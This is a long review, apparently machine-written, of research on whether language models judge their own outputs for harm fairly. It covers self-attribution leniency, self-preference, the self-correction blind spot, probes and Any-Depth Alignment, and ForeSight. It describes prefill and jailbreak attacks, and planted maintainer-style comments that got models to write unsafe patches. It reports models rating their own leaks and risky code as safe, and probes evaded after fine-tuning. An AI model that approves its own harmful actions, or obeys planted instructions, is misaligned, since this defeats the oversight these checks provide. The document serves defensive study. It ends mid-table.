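For the code risk task, Khullar and colleagues planted comments in the code files that requested unsafe practices, such as insecure shell commands, and were written to look like notes from the project's maintainers. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed these requests. Models rated the patches as less risky when they appeared in the model's own turn, and in one setting became five times as likely to approve them. The researchers don't attribute the fivefold figure to a particular model. Since every patch was unsafe, this experiment can't show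 whether the models became worse at telling safe code from unsafe code or just more permissive in general.

In the simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. (The paper's list of models includes Claude Opus 4.1 but not Claude Opus 4.) Large reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. An earlier workshop paper, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports a more typical shift. After researchers forced models to click a phishing link, the models rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

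The results for prose are mixed. When the researchers presented fixed essays on ethical questions as the judge's own, only three of ten models rated them as less harmful. The other seven rated them as more harmful, by as much as 2.4 points for Gemma 3 27B. Models were lenient again with stories about personal dilemmas, which models had written, and tended to be most lenient when judging their own. Of these tasks, the stories are the closest to a chatbot's harmful answer.

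### What triggers the leniency

Telling a model that it wrote something has little effect on how it rates the text. Khullar and colleagues presented unsafe patches in a fresh context and described them as the model's own work, as another model's work, or with no author at all. Each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. The ratings shifted much more when a patch appeared in the turn where the model had written it.

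*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. Ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, rated sets of story ingredients that models had chosen from a shared pool of 200. All ten gave higher scores to sets labelled "your own selection" than to sets labelled as another model's, regardless of who had chosen them. But the average difference was about 0.42 points on a scale from 1 to 7, or 7% of the range. Half a point out of ten is 5%, so the two findings are closer than they look. The story task also has no right answer, which probably makes it easier for a label to sway the judge.

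True authorship matters when the text is in the model's own turn. In the code tasks, the bias was strongest for work that the judge had really produced, and it often vanished when the researchers prefilled another model's work, so the models must be responding to some sign that the text is theirs. This fits with *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), which reports that models recognise and react to their own generations after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The computer-use scenarios are an exception, since ratings shifted substantially even though the judges hadn't chosen the actions.

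Stored answers are therefore a poor way to test a self-check. A developer might prefill a thousand labelled answers, find that the model judges them well, and choose a threshold from those results. In real use the model would be judging its own text, and the same threshold could miss more harm.

More reasoning doesn't reliably reduce the bias. The researchers varied how long Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the risk of its code and found no consistent trend. They suggest that where the bias weakened, the long reasoning had made the earlier text look less like the model's own.

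The cause of this leniency is still unclear. A fresh context removes both the model's turn and everything that led up to the work. In the online discussion, one reader asked how much of the bias came from this lead-up and how much from having the work in the conversation twice. An experiment could separate these possible causes by giving a fresh judge the full history as a quoted transcript.

### Self-preference and sycophancy

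*Self-preference* is a model's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of others. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare unlabelled summaries of news articles. The models favoured their own summaries, and GPT-4 identified its own 73.5% of the time. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their summaries raised their accuracy above 90%, and the better a model became at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them. When the researchers gave the summaries swapped labels, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary wrongly labelled as theirs, but only on one of the two sets of articles.

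A model could also favour its own text without recognising it. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) suggest that models favour text with low *perplexity*, meaning text whose words they find easy to predict. A model's own text usually has low perplexity. In four of six open models, the verdicts depended on perplexity in much the same way whether or not the judge had written one of the answers. GPT-4 had the strongest bias in the study. It agreed with human raters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. Wataoka and colleagues couldn't test their explanation on GPT-4 because they couldn't obtain its perplexities. Low perplexity doesn't seem to explain all of the bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on coding tasks the bias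 persisted among the most predictable texts and was stronger when the judge recognised its own output.

Some self-preference is deserved, because a strong model often has the better answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on problems with checkable solutions, using pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still chose it 86% of the time. Long reasoning before the verdict reduced this kind of error, though it did not reduce the bias that Khullar and colleagues measured.

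Even the 86% may reflect less favouritism than it seems to, because a model that got a problem wrong is also likely to judge other answers to it poorly. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge still votes for the wrong answer about as often, its mistake has little to do with authorship. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 35.3%, only 6.5 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Across their reproductions of four earlier studies, the judge's uncertainty about the right answer accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference on average.

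These objections don't apply to self-attribution bias, because the judge rates the same patch for the same difficult bug in every format. The debate does matter for whether a fresh context removes all of the leniency. If models favour familiar text, they will favour their own wherever it appears. This seems to be a small problem for code. In a fresh context, the judges Khullar and colleagues tested were only slightly more lenient towards their own patches than towards other models' patches. Medical answers may be different. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, and that hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias.

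*Sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, is a third possible source of leniency, but it should work against the pattern that Khullar and colleagues found. In a fresh context the work arrives in the user's message, so a sycophantic model should judge it more leniently there, but the models judged it more harshly.

Agreeing with a user can still lead a model to agree with itself later. *XYEval* (2026), a test of agents that receive misleading advice from users, found that the advice more than doubled the rate at which agents presented such claims as their own, with phrases like "I think". When a model later checks its work, it might then treat the user's bad idea as its own. Khullar and colleagues tested for self-approval more directly by having models rate every option in multiple-choice questions, choose one and rate them all again. The models tended to rate their chosen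 option higher the second time, on questions about harmfulness as well as correctness.

### The self-correction blind spot

In the experiments so far, researchers asked the model for a verdict. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether models correct a mistake without being asked. This setup is closer to an answer in progress because the mistake is in the model's own unfinished turn, which the model then continues.

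In the easiest example, the question is what 1 + 1 makes, and the answer given is 3. In one condition, Tsui prefills this wrong answer into the model's turn. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer. Tsui then checks whether the model arrives at the right answer and defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's turn).

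A value of 0 means the position makes no difference, and 1 means the model never recovers from an error in its own turn. The average across 14 open models without special reasoning training was 64.5%. The errors ranged from mistakes in trivial sums to flawed solutions to harder maths problems. A further test on logic and object tracking gave a similar average of 62.8%. Claude Sonnet 4, one of two closed models that Tsui tested, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

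These mistakes were off-policy, meaning the models had not generated them, which Tsui considers necessary for the comparison. When a model leaves its own mistake uncorrected, it may lack the knowledge to correct it. Tsui also collected uncorrected mistakes that the models had made and showed them to the models as someone else's, and the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. This is a lower bound on how many of their own mistakes the models had the knowledge to catch, and it is far smaller than the headline figure suggests. If harmful text behaves the same way, moving it to a fresh context would recover some of the missed harm but might leave most of it undetected.

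Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. Typical assistant training examples contain polished answers and hardly any corrections, whereas data from reasoning models is full of words like "wait". Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, most of them not about maths, cut its blind spot on school arithmetic from 97% to 35%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any fine-tuning.

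Like "Wait", the phrases used in the self-checks described earlier might prompt the model to re-examine its text and offset some of the leniency that comes from the text's position. Phan and colleagues insert a sentence that begins "Let me check" into the model's answer, and Zhao and colleagues insert "Note that this is". But Tsui studied mathematical and logical errors, and nobody seems to have tested whether such phrases help models judge harm.

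Models don't always judge their own text more leniently. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) had four models write drafts that broke a simple instruction, such as to use only capital letters. They then offered each model a correction to its own draft that a program had confirmed to be valid. The models, which still had the original conversation in view, rejected 15.3% of these corrections. Models from other families, which saw the same drafts in a new conversation, rejected 20.4%. With 85 drafts, this difference could easily be chance, and the study could have missed effects smaller than about 13 percentage points. Accepting a correction is also easier than finding a fault in a self-check for harm, where no proposed edit shows the model where to look.

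### From finished work to a prefix

No published experiment appears to have cut harmful prose off partway and had the model that wrote it judge it both in the original context and in a fresh one. The same-turn format is the closest substitute. It resembles Phan and colleagues' Progressive Self-Reflection, in which the model judges its last few dozen tokens before ending its turn. But the patches in the same-turn format were complete, and the model was told in the initial request that a rating would follow.

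The bias could be weaker or stronger for a prefix than for a complete output. After 32 tokens the model has committed itself to very little, so if commitment is the cause, the bias should affect an early check less than a late one. But an early prefix often contains only weak evidence of harm, so a small bias towards leniency can change the verdict. Suppose a model stops whenever its harm score exceeds 0.5, and it scores text 0.1 lower when the text is in its own turn. It would still stop at explicit instructions whose score falls from 0.95 to 0.85, but it would continue after an ambiguous opening whose score falls from 0.55 to 0.45.

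Phan and colleagues had the models judge text in their own turn, so the results include any leniency this format causes but don't show how large it is. The checks caught far less on the disguised word games, where the models wrote all the text themselves, than on the attacks with an off-policy prefill. Leniency may have contributed to that gap, but so may the disguise. Telling the two apart would require comparing these results with judgments made in a fresh context.

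Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the transcript and the action into a new context before asking for a verdict. Developers may prefer to ask in the existing conversation because it takes less computation. The model has already stored the results of its computations on earlier tokens, so it has to process little more than the question. In a new context, it must process the text again. For a prefix, the extra computation can be modest if the question comes last, because a second copy of the model can process the answer as it is generated and reuse its stored results at each check. Checking a 512-token answer every 32 tokens then means processing 512 extra tokens plus 16 short questions. If the copy started from scratch at each check, it would have to process 4,352 tokens of answer text.

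The evidence that fresh contexts improve reviews in general is weaker than the code results suggest. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, and then had the same model review them:

| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
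| New session, text and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Reviewing in a new session clearly beat a second review in the same session, but its lead over a single same-session review could be due to chance. Song reported a significant advantage in the first version of the paper, but withdrew the claim after finding that one run's records might not be genuine model output. The remaining records are also unverified. Song also planted the errors, so the reviewer wasn't looking for its own mistakes, which may have hidden some of the bias.

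Showing the reviewer the original request didn't help in this experiment, although the difference was again not quite significant. Leaving the request out is riskier when judging harm, because the verdict can depend on the request. But quoting it would also expose the second judge to any trick it contains.

### Models that describe themselves as harmful

Models can judge their own text leniently and still describe themselves unfavourably. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it harmful across many subjects, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) produced this effect in three sizes of GPT-4.1 by fine-tuning them on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. They asked the models to describe themselves,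 for example as harmless or harmful, without showing them any of their own answers. Then they fine-tuned the models again on correct answers or secure code.

For the trivia models, the average scores on a scale from 0 to 1 were:

| Measure | After misalignment | After realignment |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Self-described harmfulness | 0.62 | 0.14 |

Before any fine-tuning, the models scored close to zero on both measures. The misaligned models therefore did describe themselves as harmful. Across all 15 model versions, the rank correlation between self-description and behaviour was 0.79. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because the researchers scored behaviour by the worst of ten answers to each prompt. But realignment brought the self-descriptions most of the way back to normal and the behaviour less than halfway. The gap came mainly from the two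 smaller models, which described themselves as largely harmless while still giving harmful answers.

These questions concern a model's general character, so a model can answer them correctly without detecting harm in a particular text. It could correctly report that it often gives dangerous advice and still approve the dangerous sentence it has just written. Vaugrante and colleagues also caution that the fine-tuning may simply have taught the models to call themselves harmful without examining their own tendencies.

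Self-reports are less dependable for comparing different models. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) examined how often 12 models drew unwarranted conclusions about their users, and had each model audit its own output. Qwen3-8B reported the lowest rate, 13.0%, but an outside judge gave it the highest, 48.7%. Models that reported fewer problems tended to have more of them, with a rank correlation of −0.60, though the true value is very uncertain with only 12 models. This is probably because some models apply a stricter standard to the same kind of output, so a low self-reported rate may reflect lenient marking as much as good behaviour.

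## Reading the model's judgement from its internal activations

A prompted self-check depends on the model's stated answer, so leniency or an awkwardly worded question can distort the verdict. A probe avoids this by reading the model's activations. Some probes have flagged harmful text with near-perfect accuracy, even when the model kept writing. But people or other models supply the labels used to train probes, so researchers dispute whether a probe reads the model's own judgement or constructs a new one from information the model merely stores.

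### How a linear probe works

For every token, a language model computes a list of numbers at each of its layers. This list is called the token's *hidden state*, h, and has 4,096 entries in Llama 3.1 8B. It depends on the token and everything before it, so the hidden state at the latest token of an unfinished answer can carry information about the request and the whole prefix.

To build a linear probe, researchers choose a token position and a layer, and compute

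P(harmful | h) = sigmoid(w·h + b).

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns the total z into a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a hidden state had only two entries, h = (2, −1), and the probe had w = (0.9, 0.4) and b = −0.5. The total is 1.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.9, and sigmoid(0.9) is about 0.71. This is above a threshold of 0.5, so the probe flags the text.

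If the label for this text is "harmless", the score is 0.71 too high. Training then changes b and each weight in the direction that lowers the score, in proportion to the error. With a step size of 0.1, the new values are w = (0.76, 0.47) and b = −0.57, and the same hidden state scores 0.62. Training repeats this over many labelled examples, changing only w and b, not the language model.

A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on which layer it reads. In *NeuroBreak* (2025), a study of how jailbreaks work inside a model, the accuracy of probes trained on 3,600 examples rose from 76% in the shallow layers to a peak of 93% in later ones.

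Partial answers also raise the labelling problem described earlier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes probes that score every token as the model generates it, although each training label covers the entire exchange. The researchers average the scores over neighbouring tokens and weight each position's training loss by exp(z/τ), where z is the averaged score before the sigmoid and τ is a constant. With τ = 1, a position where z is 3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one where z is −4. Giving a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful answer therefore barely increases the training loss.

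### Reopening the assistant's turn

In chat models' training data, each of the model's turns opens with a fixed string of tokens called the *assistant header*, which typically contains the word "assistant" or "model" between special markers. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) inserted this header in the middle of an answer and read the hidden state there. They reasoned that because safety training mostly teaches models to refuse at the start of a turn, the header should trigger the model's assessment of harm wherever it appears.

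At each checkpoint, the software makes a temporary branch of the conversation, adds the header to it and applies a probe to the hidden state of one header token. If the probe flags the text, the software stops the answer. Otherwise it discards the branch and the answer continues.

For several of the models, the inserted tokens also end the current turn, so the prefix becomes part of the model's previous turn. Khullar and colleagues found that models rated their code leniently when it was in one of their own earlier turns. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether a fresh context would change the reading.

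They trained the probes on 30,000 answers and held back another 3,000 for validation. Two-thirds were harmless answers from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and WildJailbreak, a dataset of harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. They cut each answer to 500 tokens and took a reading every 25 tokens, which gave 600,000 training examples and 60,000 for validation. The probes were more than 99.5% accurate on the validation examples, compared with 67% for always guessing "harmless".

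Probes trained on the last written token were less accurate than probes trained on the header, at every layer and in all the model families tested. In plots of Llama 3.1's hidden states, harmful and harmless cases overlapped immediately after the request. As the answer grew, they separated clearly at the header but became more mixed at the last written token. Inserting a single header token worked far better than inserting a line break, so the benefit doesn't come simply from interrupting the answer.

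The validation accuracy is hard to interpret because the probe could score well by recognising the style of the model that wrote the harmful answers. The paper's main text gives WildChat and WildJailbreak as the source of all the answers, but according to the appendix, the harmful ones came from a GPT model that the researchers had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. Every harmful answer printed in the appendix opens with "Absolutely, here is". The researchers don't report results for a classifier trained on the words alone, which would have shown how well such habits identify the harmful answers.

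### A version without training

The second variant of Any-Depth Alignment needs no probe or labels. After inserting the header, the software lets the model write up to 20 more tokens and searches them for a refusal, such as "I cannot". If it finds one, it shows the refusal to the user and ends the answer. If not, it throws the extra tokens away.

A modified form of this variant also works on models whose activations are private. For Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers added an extra assistant message containing only the word "assistant".

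Zhang and colleagues tested both variants with harmful prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. Each prefill was the opening of a harmful answer to a test request, and these answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. The same fine-tuned GPT model generated these answers and the harmful training answers, so the tests are off-policy and the probe had already seen thousands of harmful answers from that model. Because every prefill came from a harmful answer, the refusal rate measures recall. The shortest prefills may contain little more than a promise to comply, so flagging one may mean predicting harm that has not yet appeared.

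Without a defence, most models stopped refusing after even a short prefill. On AdvBench requests, a 25-token prefill cut refusals from nearly 100% to below 10%. The probe flagged close to 100% of the prefills at every length in all the open models tested.

The training-free variant's results depended more on the model. On most of the models with strong safety training, it produced refusals more than 95% of the time, and it raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate on long prefills from between 0% and 15% to at least 90%. For Gemma 2 9B with 500-token prefills, the refusal rate ranged from 79% to 94% across four sets of requests, while the probe caught at least 99.7% on each set. The variant did worse on a small DeepSeek reasoning model, where the probe still caught nearly everything.

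### Tests on the model's own text

Zhang and colleagues also used four jailbreak attacks that alter the prompt and let the model write the answer itself. These tests are on-policy and are much better evidence about self-judgement. The software checked the answer every 25 tokens, and an attack counted as successful if no check stopped it. The table gives the average success rate on 50 AdvBench requests. "Asked" is a prompted self-check based on the one by Phute and colleagues.

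| Model | No check | Asked | Short continuation | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.0% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.0% | 0.5% | 7.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.5% | 0.5% | 19.5% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.0% | 62.5% | 31.5% | 5.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 98.0% | 35.0% | 60.0% | 2.0% |

The probe did well on every model, so it can't have learned only the style of the fine-tuned GPT. On a second set of 100 requests, its average ranged from 3.5% to 8%. Asking the model directly worked slightly better on Llama 3.1 and Gemma, but with Gemma it wrongly flagged 20.6% of the harmless but alarming-sounding prompts in XSTest, while the probe wrongly flagged 0.4%.

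The training-free variant was much weaker here than on the prefills, especially for Ministral, where 60% of attacks still succeeded. This is probably because AdvBench requests are plainly harmful, so after a prefill, a model that gets a new turn can refuse based on the request alone. When the attack has disguised the request, the model has to react to what it has written.

These success rates measure how often a check stopped the answer, whether or not the answer was harmful, so they don't directly measure accuracy on harmful text. A jailbroken model can produce useless or harmless text, and a check that lets this text through gets a worse score.

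### After fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model for a new purpose after its safety training, which can make it less likely to refuse. Zhang and colleagues kept the original probes and fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and separately on harmful answers.

Fine-tuning had little effect on the probes' performance on the prefill tests. After 1,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, they still detected more than 99% of 100-token prefills, whereas a version of Gemma with extra training to refuse partway through an answer fell from about 90% to 10% after only 50 steps. Harmful fine-tuning reduced the probe's detection rate to about 90% on Gemma 2 and left it near 100% on Llama 2.

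The results were less reassuring when the fine-tuned models wrote the text. AutoDAN is an attack that writes readable jailbreak prompts. Before fine-tuning, it got past Gemma's probe 2% of the time. Afterwards its success rates were:

| Fine-tuning steps | Ordinary data | Harmful data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 6% |
| 200 | 42% | 18% |
| 500 | 50% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 12% |

Llama 2's probe held up better, with no attack succeeding more than 18% of the time after fine-tuning on ordinary data. Oddly, ordinary data damaged Gemma's probe more than harmful data did. The scoring could partly explain this, if the model fine-tuned on ordinary data more often wrote harmless answers that the probe correctly did not flag.

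The fine-tuning added a small set of weights. Switching them off while the model processed the header lowered AutoDAN's success at 100 steps from 34% to 16%, but at 500 steps it was still 38%. A developer who changes the model should therefore retest the probe on text that the new model writes, because this failure barely shows in the prefill results.

### Forecasting from the first token

In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) used the hidden states just after an answer's first token to try to predict whether the finished answer would be harmful. There is normally no harm to detect that early, so the task is almost entirely forecasting. The answers are on-policy.

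The researchers gave requests from five safety datasets to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Three other models judged each finished answer without seeing the request, and the researchers kept only the answers on which all three agreed. This removed many of the hard cases, including 22% of Llama's answers to one dataset, HarmEval.

ForeSight is more elaborate than a single linear probe:

1. At each layer, a linear classifier learns to predict the final label, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero.
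2. The software keeps the entries of the hidden state with the largest weights, until they account for 35% of the total weight.
3. It groups entries that rise and fall together across the training examples and averages each group.
4. It combines the averages from all the layers, giving more weight to layers that predicted well, and feeds them to a small neural network.

This left 648 numbers for the final network on Llama's HarmEval answers. The table compares ForeSight with some of the alternatives on Llama's answers, averaged over the five datasets. Mistral Small is a general-purpose language model and RoBERTa is an older text classifier.

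| Method | What it saw | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForeSight | Activations after one token | 76.9% | 73.1% |
| Mistral Small 24B | Request and ten tokens | 71.6% | 61.0% |
| Linear probe, last layer | Activations after one token | 71.5% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Request and ten tokens | 71.2% | 61.5% |
| RoBERTa | Ten tokens | 68.2% | 44.7% |

A linear probe did about as well as a guard model with 8 billion parameters that was given the request and ten times as much of the answer. The probe had the advantage of being trained on labels from the same three judges, whereas Qwen3Guard and Mistral Small were not. RoBERTa was also trained on those labels, but it seems to have learned very little. In another experiment, its F1 was 49.84% whether it was trained on a quarter of the data or all of it, which suggests that it classified every answer the same way.

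For Qwen3, ForeSight averaged 92.1% accuracy and 76.7% F1. Qwen3 rarely gave harmful answers, which makes high accuracy easy to reach, and RoBERTa reached 91.6%. In all of HarmEval, the judges agreed on only nine harmful answers from Qwen3. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 94 answers, one of them harmful. ForeSight's HarmEval scores of 98.94% accuracy and 83.06% F1 would result from catching that answer and wrongly flagging one other.

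The arithmetic also suggests that the paper mixes two versions of F1. ForeSight's figure appears to average the F1 for harmful answers with the F1 for harmless ones, while the figure for Latent Guard, an earlier method based on hidden states, covers only harmful answers. On Qwen3's HarmEval answers, the paper reports 50% for Latent Guard, but ForeSight's formula would give about 74%. On Llama's answers to CatQA, the mismatch favors Latent Guard, which scores higher than ForeSight in the paper but probably wouldn't if both were scored with the same formula.

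ForeSight was much weaker on unfamiliar datasets. When it was trained on one dataset and tested on the other four, its average F1 was 42% to 59% for Llama and 59% to 72% for Qwen3. Random guessing on balanced data would score 50% with F1 averaged over both classes.

Some of what ForeSight detects may be the nature of the request. Some of its false alarms were sensitive requests that received a safe or evasive answer. The researchers argue that the first token adds information, because their classifier did worse on the hidden state before it. But they had trained the classifier on the state after the first token, so it may have been a poor fit for the earlier one. Training a second classifier on the earlier state would have been a fairer comparison.

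### The objection that a probe supplies its own judgement

A probe learns from labels that the model never sees. A researcher could label every text about cooking as harmful and train an accurate probe on those labels. The probe's accuracy would show that the activations contain enough information to identify the subject, not that the model judges cooking to be harmful.

Belinkov's review of the method, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), points out that a probe may predict a property from a model's activations even if the model does not use that property in its own predictions. Researchers train the probe after the model and for a different task, so its success shows only that the activations are correlated with the property. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this by training models on data in which a property had the same value in every example, so that it could not help with the task.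 Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations.

To check how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself, researchers can train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the real one. If the real probe scores 95% and the random one 60%, the difference is 35 points. A large difference means the probe isn't just memorising examples. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has seen test questions in training, also compares the probe with the best classifier that uses only surface differences between the two groups of texts. Neither comparison shows whether the model uses the information the probe finds.

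Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for treating an internal state as something like a belief. They write about beliefs that a sentence is true, but the conditions also make sense for a judgement that a text is harmful:

- *Accuracy*: the state matches the facts in cases where the model should know them.
- *Coherence*: it stays the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, and reverses when the meaning does.
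- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading it works across subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on it to decide what to write.

A probe can be accurate on one set of sentences without detecting what it is meant to detect. Herrmann and Levinstein describe earlier testing a probe for truth that was more than 80% accurate on a set of common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probe had detected something that coincided with truth in its training data.

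### What generalisation can establish

One reply to this objection is that the probes also worked on new data. Zhang and colleagues trained each probe once, then used it on other sets of requests, under attacks absent from its training data, and on text by a different author. A probe that relied on accidental features of its training data should have failed. The on-policy results in particular suggest that the probe detects a fairly general feature of harmful answers.

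Probes for harmful requests have a much worse record. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful questions from ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out questions from the same datasets, but they caught at most 43% of harmful requests from two unfamiliar datasets, and in some cases none. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95% accuracy on the familiar data, so high scores there required hardly any understanding of harm.

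The researchers then replaced the harmful part of each request, for example turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged most of the harmless versions. When the researchers reworded these versions to remove phrasing typical of the harmful datasets, the probes correctly classified between 83% and 100% of them as harmless. Flagging the original harmless versions is a clear failure of coherence, but it may reflect the training data more than the models. If all the harmful examples are phrased one way and the harmless ones another, a probe can separate them without learning anything subtler than phrasing.

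Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on better-matched data from XSTest. This dataset pairs questions such as how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person, so the alarming words appear in both classes. Tsatsos tested each probe on types of question it had not seen. The AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.93 for four models, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. On OR-Bench, a separate set of requests, the probes' AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, and the text-only classifier's fell to 0.64. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, so they evidently detect some mixture of harm and the appearance of harm.

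Thresholds transferred even less well than rankings. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe requests in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench. Poor threshold transfer could also explain some of the collapse in *False Sense of Security*, since those experiments measured accuracy at a fixed threshold.

Tsatsos trained these probes on base models and applied them unchanged to the chat versions. The AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.006 and +0.027. The models therefore apparently represented whether a request looks harmful before they learned to refuse, presumably because this helps with predicting text.

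These experiments concern requests, and a growing answer gives a probe more information. Even so, they make it risky to infer from high accuracy alone that the model is judging harm. A probe that generalises well is less likely to have learned a quirk of one dataset, but it may still be detecting a general feature of harmful text that the model carries in its activations without using.

### What the training-free variant can establish

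The training-free variant is a stronger reply because it uses no outside labels, and the model itself writes the refusal after the header. In the on-policy tests, average attack success fell from 76.5% to 19.5% for Gemma and from 72.0% to 7.5% for Llama 3.1. In many of those cases, information in the conversation did change what the model wrote once it had a new turn.

This alone does not show that the model was judging its answer. The request is still in the context, so the model may be judging the request again instead. The on-policy tests make that less likely, since the model had already failed to refuse the same prompt once, but a cleaner test would pair a harmless request with a harmful prefix.

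The probe and the refusal may also depend on different information. Zhang and colleagues looked for a connection by tracking internal features associated with refusal in Gemma 2. On a harmful prompt, these features were almost inactive throughout the answer and became active at the inserted header. This result fits their account, but it comes from one example, and the tool they used to find the features was built for the base version of the model.

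With Ministral, the probe let through 2% of attacks, while the short continuation let through 60%. The model may have recognised the harm and failed to act on it. Or its activations may have contained enough information about the text for a trained classifier to recognise harm, while the model itself made no such judgement. Both explanations fit these results equally well. An operator who only wants to stop the answer may not care which is right, but if the second is, the probe's accuracy would be weak evidence of the model's ability to judge itself.

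*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) suggests a behavioural approach. If a model acts as if it holds a belief, a single number should predict its answers to many differently worded questions. For harm, researchers could compare a probe's score for a prefix with the model's verdicts under several versions of a prompted self-check. A close match would support the idea that the probe and the self-check reflect the same judgement.

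A more direct test is to change the activations and measure the effect on the model's behaviour. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes earlier work on language that did this by removing a property from the activations, with random directions removed as a control. For Any-Depth Alignment, the test would be to remove the direction the probe uses and check whether the model still refuses after the header.

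*ForeSight* reports a small version of such a test. The researchers kept the first token of each answer and shifted its hidden state away from the direction associated with harm. The share of harmful answers fell from 79% to 70%. A random shift reduced it to 74%, and a shift towards harm raised it to 81%. The percentages appear to come from a few dozen answers each, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

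They also took 25 requests that had led to harmful answers and sampled new first tokens until ForeSight's score was low. This succeeded for 21 requests, and 17 of the new answers were safe. The researchers call this a preliminary check and don't report how many answers would have become safe with a randomly chosen first token.

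## How accuracy changes as more of the answer is written

To measure how quickly a judge improves as it is given more of the same answer, Mishra and colleagues cut 6,998 answers at every tenth of their length. Their judges were classifiers that had not written the answers, so the results indicate how much evidence an answer contains at each stage but do not test self-judgement. ForeSight and the on-policy tests of Any-Depth Alignment do not show this rate of improvement, because ForeSight judged each answer only once and the Any-Depth Alignment tests counted only whether some check stopped the answer.

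### Cutting answers at every tenth

Seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families wrote the full set of 41,944 answers. The prompts included ordinary requests, plainly harmful instructions and prompt injections (texts meant to override a system's instructions). Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judged whether each answer complied with a malicious intent and labelled 3.66% of the answers harmful.

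The researchers fine-tuned five classifiers on prompts with complete answers. They then tested each classifier on the prompt alone and added the answer a tenth at a time until it was complete. With 30% of the answer visible, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of the AUPRC they achieved on complete answers. Llama Guard's AUPRC was 0.05 with the prompt alone, about 0.78 with 30% of the answer and 0.885 with the complete answer. For four of the five classifiers, most of the improvement over the prompt alone came with the first 10% of the answer.

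The range of 85% to 95% makes the early part of the answer look more informative than it is, because most of the classifiers did fairly well before seeing any of it:

| Classifier | AUPRC, prompt only | AUPRC, complete answer | Prompt-only score as a share of the final one |
|---|---|---|---|
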